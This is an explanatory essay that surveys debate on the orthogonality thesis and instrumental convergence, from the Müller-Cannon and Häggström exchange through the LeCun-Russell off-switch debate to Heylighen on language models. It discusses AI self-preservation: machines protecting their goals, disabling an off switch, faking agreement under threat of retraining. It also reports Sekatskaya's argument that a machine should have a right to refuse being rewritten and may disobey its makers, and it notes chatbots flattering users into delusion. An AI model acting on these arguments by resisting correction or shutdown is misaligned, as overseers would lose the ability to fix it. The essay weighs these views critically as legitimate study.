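Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think a machine would escape human control if it had much more of the intelligence people have, which they call general intelligence and which includes reflecting on one's goals. But they think orthogonality is true only of instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the argument is invalid, because its conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

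They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so a greater intellect should be able to do the same. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do in life.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would escape control. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has no information about the world beyond the board. A game-playing machine becomes dangerous only if it can reason beyond the game and work out that seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents would help it win more often. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order,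 with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its view like the general, they ask why it would stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

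In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that people can, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent agent can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it, because it is false. Whether the machine accepts that some things are more important than winning at Go depends on what "important" means. If it means important for winning at Go, the machine will correctly reject the idea. If it means important for reducing suffering, the machine can accept the idea and keep playing, because it was never trying to reduce suffering.

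Müller and Cannon's example of a general who gives up a battle does not support their case, because she does it to win the war. She changes an instrumental goal to serve a higher one, which is what instrumental rationality is for. They also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, but the adult has another aim, which is for both players to enjoy the game. Neither example shows someone giving up a final goal without having another aim. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to escape human control could probably question its final goal, but they don't show that it would have a motive to change it.

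They consider the reply that no goal is really better than any other, and object that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption. Häggström's argument depends on it only to rule out the view that moral truths exist and that every sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and act on them. He accepts that his argument fails if that view is true.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "intelligence" covers. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts orthogonality and calls the ability to judge ends "wisdom", which a machine could lack however intelligent it was. Someone who counts wisdom as part of intelligence can say that the paperclip-maker isn't truly intelligent, but it could still plan better than all of us. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage, perhaps cause a catastrophe, though they don't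 think it would be a superintelligence.

### Why a goal tends to protect itself

Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, has ten days left to run, and its goal is to make as many as possible. At the end of the first day, someone suggests that it should look after forests instead. It can judge this suggestion only by how many paperclips would result. It will make 1,000 if it keeps its goal, but only the 100 it has already made if it switches. So it keeps its goal, even if it can foresee that it would be satisfied looking after trees.

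Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, so the machine will still switch wire suppliers. The result also depends on how the machine evaluates the future. In the table below, dropping the paperclip goal means replacing it with one so easy that the machine earns 1,000 points a day for doing nothing.

| What the machine adds up | Keeps the goal | Drops it after day one |
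|---|---|---|
| Paperclips over all ten days | 1,000 | 100 |
| Paperclips on day one only | 100 | 100 |
| Each day's score under the goal it has that day | 1,000 | 9,100 |

A machine that scores only day one has no reason to keep or drop its goal. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, it has a strong reason to switch to a trivial goal. Let *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) be the score that its goal on day *t* gives to the state of the world that day. A machine that protects its goal maximises the sum of *V*₁(*s*ₜ), scoring every day by the goal it has on day one, while a machine that swaps goals maximises the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). Developers who want ten days of work would have little use for a machine that swaps goals.

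Even a machine that plans ahead may sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. Bostrom mentions an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trade with it. Häggström imagines that the paperclip-maker is captured by a more powerful machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. In return, the captor offers to keep a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip-maker accepts because changing its goal will now result in more paperclips than keeping it.

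*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal in any environment. They don't refute a weaker version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. In the Kebnekaise case, the machine never discovers that paperclips are pointless.

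Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. But they argue that an agent that drops the goal of making paperclips no longer wants them by the time it fails to make any, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. This will take her two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get one.

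The critic is right if having a goal means caring now about what happens later, which planning normally requires. Southan and colleagues could reject that account of goals, but they would still conclude only that dropping a goal isn't irrational. Southan said in the discussion that the paper isn't a prediction of what agents will do, and found it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for other reasons, such as how people build them.

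### Changing, conflicting and vague goals

People sometimes change what they care about most. A soldier may become a pacifist. Bostrom considers someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another, or want the experience of being a parent. If so, an existing goal explains the change. Häggström thinks people try out different aims in life partly because they can't see clearly what they want, whereas the paperclip-maker knows exactly what it wants.

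This explanation can be applied too broadly. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't find a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had the simple paperclip goal, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. On that reasoning, no change of goal could count against his theory, and he admits that it has "a bit of circularity". The human cases suggest that a highly intelligent mind need not have fixed final goals. But they don't show that its goals would improve, since some pacifists also become soldiers. Armstrong's examples of brilliant scientists include both Charles Darwin, a humanitarian, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological weapons experiments on prisoners.

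An agent with several goals can use one to criticise another. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 point and each hectare of forest at 100, and could build a factory that would make 5,000 paperclips but destroy 80 hectares. The factory is worth 5,000 − 8,000 = −3,000 points, so the machine doesn't build it. If it expected its interest in paperclips to grow until it cleared the forest anyway, it would have a motive to weaken that interest now. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. Such reflection could make a machine safer if it already cared about people, but a machine that cared only about paperclips and staples could reflect indefinitely without finding a reason to care about people.

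Orthogonality is harder to defend when goals are vague. The paperclip-maker can protect its goal because it is clear what counts as a paperclip. A machine whose goal is for a town to thrive has to work out what thriving means, and its answer may change as it becomes more intelligent. Keeping its original goal doesn't tell it which answer to use, because both are interpretations of that goal. Its intelligence therefore influences what it pursues. One commenter on Armstrong's draft thought that people have only loose tendencies of this kind, and that minds like ours might acquire definite goals only by doing philosophy. But a machine's reasoning could lead to a harmless goal or a dangerous one, since it might conclude that a thriving town has more trees or that it has fewer people.

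Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a range of possibilities between a machine that can keep any goal and one that must end up moral. In this picture, a machine's final goal can change as the machine reflects, until it reaches a stable goal, one that further reflection would not change. Nearly every goal is stable if orthogonality is right, but only one is if every intelligent mind must discover and obey the same morality. The number might also be somewhere in between, in which case developers would have to find out which stable goals people could live with and start the machine close enough to one of them.

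## Whether a machine that knew right from wrong would act on it

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them, as it would discover truths of physics, and then act on them. This is a better reason to expect benign machines than the claim that rational minds never fight, because it explains where a machine's concern for people would come from. Häggström discussed the idea in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and later called it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three contested claims to be true.

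1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. This view is moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which claims those are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

A paperclip-making machine would then learn that killing people is wrong and would stop, whatever goals its makers had given it. Häggström, who is sceptical, remarks that we would be living in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws guaranteed that anything intelligent enough would work for the good.

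Moral internalism, a weaker version of the claim about acting, is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. Dung, a philosopher who criticised the argument in 2024, grants that realism and internalism are both fairly popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of metaethicists, who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, slightly fewer than the 44.80 per cent who favoured externalism, the view that a person can make a moral judgement without having any motive to act on it.

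The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both views could be as low as 65.35 + 41.18 − 100 = 6.53 per cent. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 27 per cent. Dung thinks it is clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share lower than that.

The two views are hard to reconcile. If moral judgements express desires, as some anti-realists think, it is easy to see why they motivate people. It is harder to see why beliefs about facts would, since someone can believe that an antibiotic cures an infection without wanting to take it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that real moral facts would have to motivate everyone who grasped them, and he concluded that there were none because nothing else in the world is like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia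 of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Mackie took his picture of such facts from Plato, who would have trusted philosopher-kings with unchecked power because their knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination. People who expect a superintelligence to be moral are relying on something close to Plato's view. Almost all present-day philosophers, including internalists, reject that view because they think other desires can outweigh a moral motive.

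### Whether it would find the moral truths

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly all reach the same result, and if moral truths work the same way, all three could agree on those too. She thinks this gives "a decent chance" of agreement but no certainty, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how to discover them.

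One online defence of the argument goes further. On this view, a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. No experiment reveals such truths, so a machine that can work them out by reasoning should be able to work out moral truths too.

A commenter replied that false moral views, unlike false mathematical ones, need not lead to contradictions. The commenter pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many clusters, each a consistent set of beliefs. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands towards greater consistency, so the cluster it reaches depends on where it started, and nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others. For example, a mind that started out valuing paperclips might reach a consistent ethics based on them.

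The defender answered that reasoning also lets people grasp new truths. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and the defender said that such a man could come to see by reflecting that this is irrational. But Parfit's man already knows that the pain will be real and that "Tuesday" is only a label. The claim that a more intelligent man would care about the pain assumes that intelligence includes wanting the right things, which is the point in dispute. The example therefore doesn't help the defender, though it also doesn't show that reflection never reveals a moral truth.

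A machine might also lack the experience that moral knowledge requires. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a machine that feels nothing could know everything people have written about pain and still not understand why it is bad. The defender suggested that such a machine would try to acquire feelings, just as people might try something if aliens told them it was the only thing good in itself. But a machine would do this only if it already cared about finding out what is good.

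The same defender put the probability of moral realism at 85 per cent, then raised it to 92.5 per cent by adding half of the remainder. The defender's reason was that if realism is false, nothing matters and human extinction would be no loss. The addition is a mistake because a machine cannot discover moral truths that do not exist, so the chance that moral truth makes it benign cannot exceed 85 per cent. People who reject realism can also still care whether everyone dies. Häggström rejects it and says he still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

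### Knowing without caring

Internalists point out that people's motives reliably follow their moral judgements. If Jones protests outside an abortion clinic and a friend then convinces her that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists think this is because making a moral judgement includes having a motive to act on it. Externalists think it is because Jones, like most people, wants to do what is right, and a machine might not have that desire.

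The externalists' main example is the amoralist, someone who judges acts to be right or wrong but is completely indifferent. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday cases. Internalists usually reply that a true amoralist is impossible, and that these people are insincere or don't fully grasp moral concepts. For example, an unrepentant criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell a judge that what he did was wrong, and mean only that other people call it wrong.

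Dung thinks this reply makes internalism useless as a prediction about machines. A professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers on why killing is wrong and not care at all. A strong internalist will say that she isn't really judging killing to be wrong, but won't deny that such a professor could exist. A superintelligence might resemble her. It could explain why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that its moral judgement had not been genuine, which, Dung writes, "is not comforting."

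In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) similarly separates knowledge from motive. Lu proposes that a machine would have an ethics of its own only if it could reason about morality, intended to do what was right, and could revise its principles. A machine could be able to reason about morality without intending to do what was right. A machine that met all three conditions might also arrive at an ethics unlike any human one.

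The best answer to Dung is that the professor's indifference is a failure of understanding. Some philosophers hold that a person who fully understands a situation, including what it means for everyone in it, will want to act well. A superintelligence would understand more than we do, and perhaps it would have this kind of understanding too. But it could become extremely powerful without it. It would need to predict what people will call wrong, how they will react and which arguments will persuade them, and the professor can do all of that. Bostrom allows for this case when he says that an agent could plan flawlessly but lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be moral would have to show that the kind of understanding that motivates people also makes a mind better at predicting and planning.

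Even a machine that judged sincerely might not act on its judgement. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Most also accept that other desires can outweigh moral motives. Suppose a machine's judgement that killing is wrong gives it a motive worth 50 points to spare a town, but clearing the town for a factory would produce 5,000 paperclips worth one point each. The machine would clear the town despite its moral motive. Bostrom observes that orthogonality requires only that a machine's other desires be strong enough to override any motives its moral beliefs produce.

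### Whether learning brings morality with it

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives a reason to think that moral motives might make a mind more capable. He is interested in what makes an agent respond reliably to things like harm, intention and fairness. He suggests that this ability may share a source with the ability to learn about the world, rather than being a separate part that engineers could add to a finished intelligence or leave out. In that case, removing it would seriously damage the agent's other abilities.

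His main evidence comes from children. An infant has to trust her eyes and ears before she has evidence that they are reliable. She has to trust adults in the same way, or she would never find out whom to trust. To predict what adults will do, she has to represent what they want and believe, even when it differs from her own view. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who has failed at a task, without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist rules from authority figures when the rules seem harmful or unfair.

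Railton also compares children with chimpanzees. A two-year-old child working alone solves problems about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. But children that age spontaneously join others in a shared task and divide what they gain, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton thinks this willingness to cooperate made language and accumulated knowledge possible, and so explains much of what we call human intelligence.

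Dung replies that a machine could be an excellent moral reasoner and still not care about morality. This answers people who infer good goals from good reasoning, but it doesn't fully answer Railton, because toddlers who help a stranger have a motive as well as a skill. Dung says a critic of orthogonality would have to show that some abilities can't be learned without particular final goals, and Railton comes close to arguing this, at least for children.

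The argument applies less clearly to machines. A child has to cooperate because she depends on other people for food, protection and most of what she knows. A machine can learn from a library of human writing, and so benefit from centuries of cooperation without offering any in return. Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well by exploiting others. He answers that no known community consists mainly of such people, and that building a community of learners is harder than exploiting one. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn much faster if they shared their driving data than if each kept its own for an advantage. But cars could cooperate with each other without giving any weight to pedestrians' safety. Railton himself notes that as infants learn more about social life, they begin to favour familiar people and members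 of their own group.

Railton also draws support from research on psychopaths, which found serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others, though films often show them as supremely rational. So in people, indifference to morality tends to go with poor planning. This might be because moral learning improves planning, because impulsive people find both difficult, or because one brain abnormality causes both. Only the first explanation supports Railton, and it would still be about human brains. A single psychopath who planned superbly would also show that someone can be indifferent to morality and still plan well. Railton presents the evidence as only suggestive.

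Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Intelligence may have helped them to see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish, and they hardly needed exceptional intelligence to oppose a government that persecuted them. Knowledge can also improve the behaviour of people who already care about others. Learning how much stealing hurts its victims may lead a child to stop, but only if the child cares about them.

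### Agreement without control

Sekatskaya, a philosopher at Bochum and Cologne, thinks machines might come to share human values even if there are no moral truths. She argues that any intelligent beings that live together might arrive at similar rules, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies because both have to move through water. One such rule might be a ban on killing members of their own group, since groups without one tend to die out. Machines could also pick up human morality from the text they are trained on.

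She recognises that a machine able to rewrite itself could delete whatever moral sense it had acquired. In reply, she imagines someone offering you a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies and might make you enjoy killing them. You would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because you care about babies now. A machine that truly identified with its concern for people would refuse to delete that concern for the same reason.

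This explains why a machine might keep good values, but it applies equally to bad ones. A machine that cared only about paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about babies. The hope therefore depends on how the machine acquires its values, and convergent evolution is a weak guarantee that they will be good. A rule against killing members of one's own group protects people only if machines count people as members. Sekatskaya adds that the machines must live in a society where cooperation still benefits everyone, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal for trade also requires this.

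She doesn't expect good values to last if people force them on a machine. A machine threatened with deletion or retraining would have reason to fake agreement, she argues, so it should be free to develop its own character and have a legal right not to be rewritten by others. That might make genuine agreement more likely, but it would also prevent people from correcting a machine whose values had turned out badly.

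A machine that knew right from wrong might still disobey its makers. If it discovered that their list of values was wrong, Sekatskaya writes, it would be "morally obligated to disobey our demands". She expects one disagreement to be about the machine's own status, because people treat it as a tool while it may regard itself as a moral agent. If a machine refused to let its makers retrain it and said that retraining would be wrong, it might have understood something about ethics that they had missed, or it might be protecting a goal that would ruin them. Its explanation could be equally persuasive in both cases.

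### Whether a moral machine would spare us

If the argument is right, and a superintelligence discovers the true morality and follows it, whether people survive depends on what that morality requires. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom considers the possibility that it is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that accepted this would try to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill us all to convert them. If a kilogram of brain yielded 1 unit of pleasure a second and a kilogram of hedonium yielded 1,000, for example, each kilogram of brain it spared would mean 999 fewer units a second.

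Häggström describes a bleaker case in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). If every life actually contains more suffering than pleasure, the best possible total of pleasure minus suffering is zero, and a machine could reach it only by ending all sentient life. Most people say they are fairly happy, but Häggström doesn't see why evolution couldn't have given us delusions about that.

Under some other moral theories, killing innocent people is wrong no matter how much good it would do. If one of those theories is true, a moral machine would leave us alive. But philosophers haven't settled which kind of theory is right, so we can't conclude that a moral machine would be safe.

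Some writers accept the consequence. Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon think calling such an outcome a "risk" would go against the spirit of the word. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes people, some of them AI researchers, who think it would be good on the whole if more advanced sentient beings replaced humanity. But human extinction would still be an existential catastrophe even if it were morally justified, and although these views give their holders a reason not to fear it, they don't show that it won't happen.

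The chance that machines would become moral could even increase the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the true morality and obeying it, and that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if it doesn't. If a moral machine were certain to spare us, the overall risk would be 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent. If there were a 25 per cent chance that the true morality required our extinction, the overall risk would be 8 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent we would face if machines had no chance of becoming moral.

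If machines don't become moral by themselves, their designers may have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best overall. Bostrom suggests a compromise if hedonistic utilitarianism is true. The machine would turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but leave the Milky Way to people and animals. Because a hundred billion other galaxies would still be available, only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure would be lost. Bostrom would be inclined to choose this option and thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

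Häggström disagrees, although he shares the preference. He argues that the other galaxies fare the same either way, so only the Milky Way matters in judging the choice. There the compromise might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Under the morality that Bostrom supposes to be true, this choice would be far worse than every other wrong ever done on Earth. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

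## Whether a machine would want anything of its own

A superintelligence might be harmless even without morality, because it would want only what people had asked for. Humans compete, dominate one another and cling to life because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Engineers design machines, so a machine would have these urges only if somebody put them there. On this view, people who fear AI are guilty of anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were human.

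Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that intelligence finds new ways to reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. He made this point after the website Edge invited comments in November 2014 on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's response to warnings by Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk. Pinker wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a comment quoted in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) added that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems with no wish to dominate anyone.

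Popular Science published an adapted excerpt from Steven Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* as *We're told to fear robots*. In it, he writes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks a designed mind could resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence helps an animal survive but doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone. They concluded that dominance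 has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These examples show that a clever animal need not be domineering, which counts against Hawking's early remark that humans "couldn't compete". They don't count against his later anthill story, because the man who floods the anthill has no urge to dominate ants. The male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate. This fits a different explanation, that animals fight when fighting gets them something they want. A machine might also have something to gain from fighting, even though it has no testosterone.

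As MIRI pointed out, Pinker's premise that goals don't come with intelligence is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis allows for a mind as selfless as a shmoo, but also for one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Jets don't seize cattle because they have no goal that cattle would serve. If an aircraft planned its own flights and had orders to bring back as much beef as possible, farmers would have reason to worry.

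### Wanting without feeling

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, replied to Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, March 2017). He repeated Pinker's point about false analogies with human minds, and added that a computer would need emotions to "want" to turn the world into paperclips. He quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI able to want anything would live in a world of rewards and punishments, including punishments from us.

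Shermer made the same case in an article for *Skeptic*. Torres (2017) answered it in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bulldozer can wreck a city without feelings if someone wedges its throttle forward. A heat-seeking missile needs no emotion to strike its target, an example Torres takes from Häggström. The missile "wants" to hit an aircraft only in the sense that it changes course whenever the aircraft does, but that is enough to make it dangerous.

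The missile, however, doesn't try to stop its operators from recalling it. To do that, it would have to understand that a recall would make it miss, and have some way of preventing one. So a dangerous machine could do without emotions, but it would need to plan. Chorost's punishments are only partly reassuring because a machine that can plan could avoid them either by behaving well or by preventing anyone from punishing it.

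Torres goes too far in the other direction by suggesting that a machine with 90 per cent of our values might be as useless as a telephone number with nine correct digits out of ten. Some errors in a machine's values would be that serious, but a machine that shared all our values except our love of music would presumably leave us alive in a world with less music.

### The robot that fetches the coffee

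Russell's usual reply to LeCun is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even a robot with no survival instinct would have a reason to survive until it had delivered the coffee. When LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, several researchers argued about this in the comments, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their exchange.

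Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the situations an agent can be in, its possible actions, the probability of each result and the reward. In this example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robot. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore part of the best plan, and would be even if the chance of being stopped were one in a million.

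Zador denied that this would be the best plan in real life, because people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button created a 5 per cent chance that somebody would destroy the robot before it reached the coffee, the robot's expected score would be only 0.95 points, and it would do better to leave the human alone. Zador added that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

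LeCun's main answer was that engineers would add a safeguard to the objective. If the robot lost 100 points for harming a person, pressing the button would leave it with 1 − 100 = −99 points. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but nobody would be stupid enough to build. He also said that people could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, that any machine can be physically attacked, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it, given similar computing power.

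LeCun accepted that a machine could have reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct. He thought this mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build a superintelligence gave it foolish objectives and no safeguards.

Russell replied with an example that LeCun had raised. Facebook once chose what to show people by maximising clicks, and later dropped that objective. LeCun thought this showed that companies correct their mistakes, while Russell thought it showed that capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but the company could correct its system because the system didn't plan ways to prevent the correction.

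Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that people "somehow" could not modify. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1 per cent chance of eight billion people dying amounts to eight million expected deaths.

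Russell worried that a coffee robot, like the paperclip-maker, would have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. LeCun expected that if a machine became too clever for people to manage, equally powerful AI systems could set its objectives. Bengio answered that the learned models that researchers already use as judges in training tend to be biased, and that much research remained. He also worried that as systems became more powerful, their mistakes would spread further and leave less time to react. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* doubts that the participants changed their minds much, and finds confusion on both sides.

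Pinker shares LeCun's confidence in engineers. He calls the Midas stories "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but careless enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand an instruction. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints his remark that a system pursuing one goal and oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid". But Pinker says elsewhere that goals are separate from intelligence. If so, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and not want to do it.

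Pinker's point about testing is stronger. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the last century. But engineers and governments achieved this partly by studying accident statistics, which is possible only if enough people survive the accidents to study them. And no one can safely test how a machine behaves when it is able to overpower its makers.

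Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that AI, like bridges, will automatically be safe, and he listed Russell among the experts who were not worried. Torres objected to the listing. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) dismissed the danger as hypothetical and said most AI researchers did too. Russell's view was clear enough from the Facebook exchange, where he wrote, "We need to change the way we do AI."

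### Living things and language models

Pinker and LeCun made their argument before language models became widespread. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, updated it in August 2026 in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He starts from what makes something alive. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, using food and energy from outside, and dies if the process stops. Things can therefore be good or bad for an organism in a way they can't be for a river, which does nothing to refill itself in a drought.

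Natural selection eliminates organisms that make fatal mistakes, so organisms benefit from being able to avoid those mistakes. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they substitute for natural selection, stopping a harmful action before it kills the organism. Mechanisms that evolved later can prevent harm earlier. Pain makes someone pull back from a thorn bush, while foresight keeps them from stepping into it. Since organisms also had to compete for food and mates, many evolved selfishness and a drive for status.

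A language model has no such history. It produces text for people and takes its goals from them. Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. He expects models to be submissive rather than domineering, because developers and customers select them for usefulness. But he sees a danger in this, because a chatbot that tries to please everyone may encourage a user's delusions. He notes that some users have become psychotic or killed themselves.

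Heylighen also thinks that language models have absorbed human values from the text they learned from. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly produce words such as "morally wrong", because people usually write that. This reassures Heylighen, and Pinker reaches the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise, that intelligence and values are separate.

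Human writing contains more than good values, however. Crime novels and history books are full of plans for murder and for overthrowing governments, though Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that a model's training texts would include such plans. These books are also full of people who want power and fear death. A machine that learned its values by imitating us could pick up these motives without having evolved. This makes it harder to accuse people of anthropomorphism when they worry about a machine trained on human behaviour.

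### The frame problem

Heylighen also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal could not be very intelligent. A robot about to make coffee could check whether opening the cupboard will change the price of milk, whether the kettle will still be a kettle after it is moved, or whether the colour of the curtains matters. People ignore such questions without noticing them, but a robot that had to consider each one before dismissing it would never make the coffee. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without examining everything that might be.

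Chess shows how quickly possibilities multiply. With about 30 moves available at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. The real world is even harder to plan for. A paperclip-maker that set out to remove every obstacle would have to deal with termites, floods, sunspots and nesting birds as well as people. If it replaced its wooden beams with metal ones because of termites, it would then have to prevent rust.

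Organisms cope because their many values direct their attention to what matters, and Heylighen thinks language models cope because they have learned from people which next steps are plausible. A model asked to increase paperclip production would therefore never suggest using human flesh, except perhaps because its training text included Bostrom's example. A machine stripped of all values but one would lose this guidance and be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities. Heylighen concludes that the scenarios in which such a machine destroys humanity are astronomically implausible.

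He is right that no machine could examine every option and choose the best. But it doesn't follow that the values which guide its attention have to be human ones. A chess program that looks six moves ahead and considers all 30 possible moves each time examines 729 million sequences. If it considers only the three most promising moves, it examines 729. It can learn which moves are promising from the games it has won and lost. The program is then very good at picking out what is relevant, and its only goal is to win.

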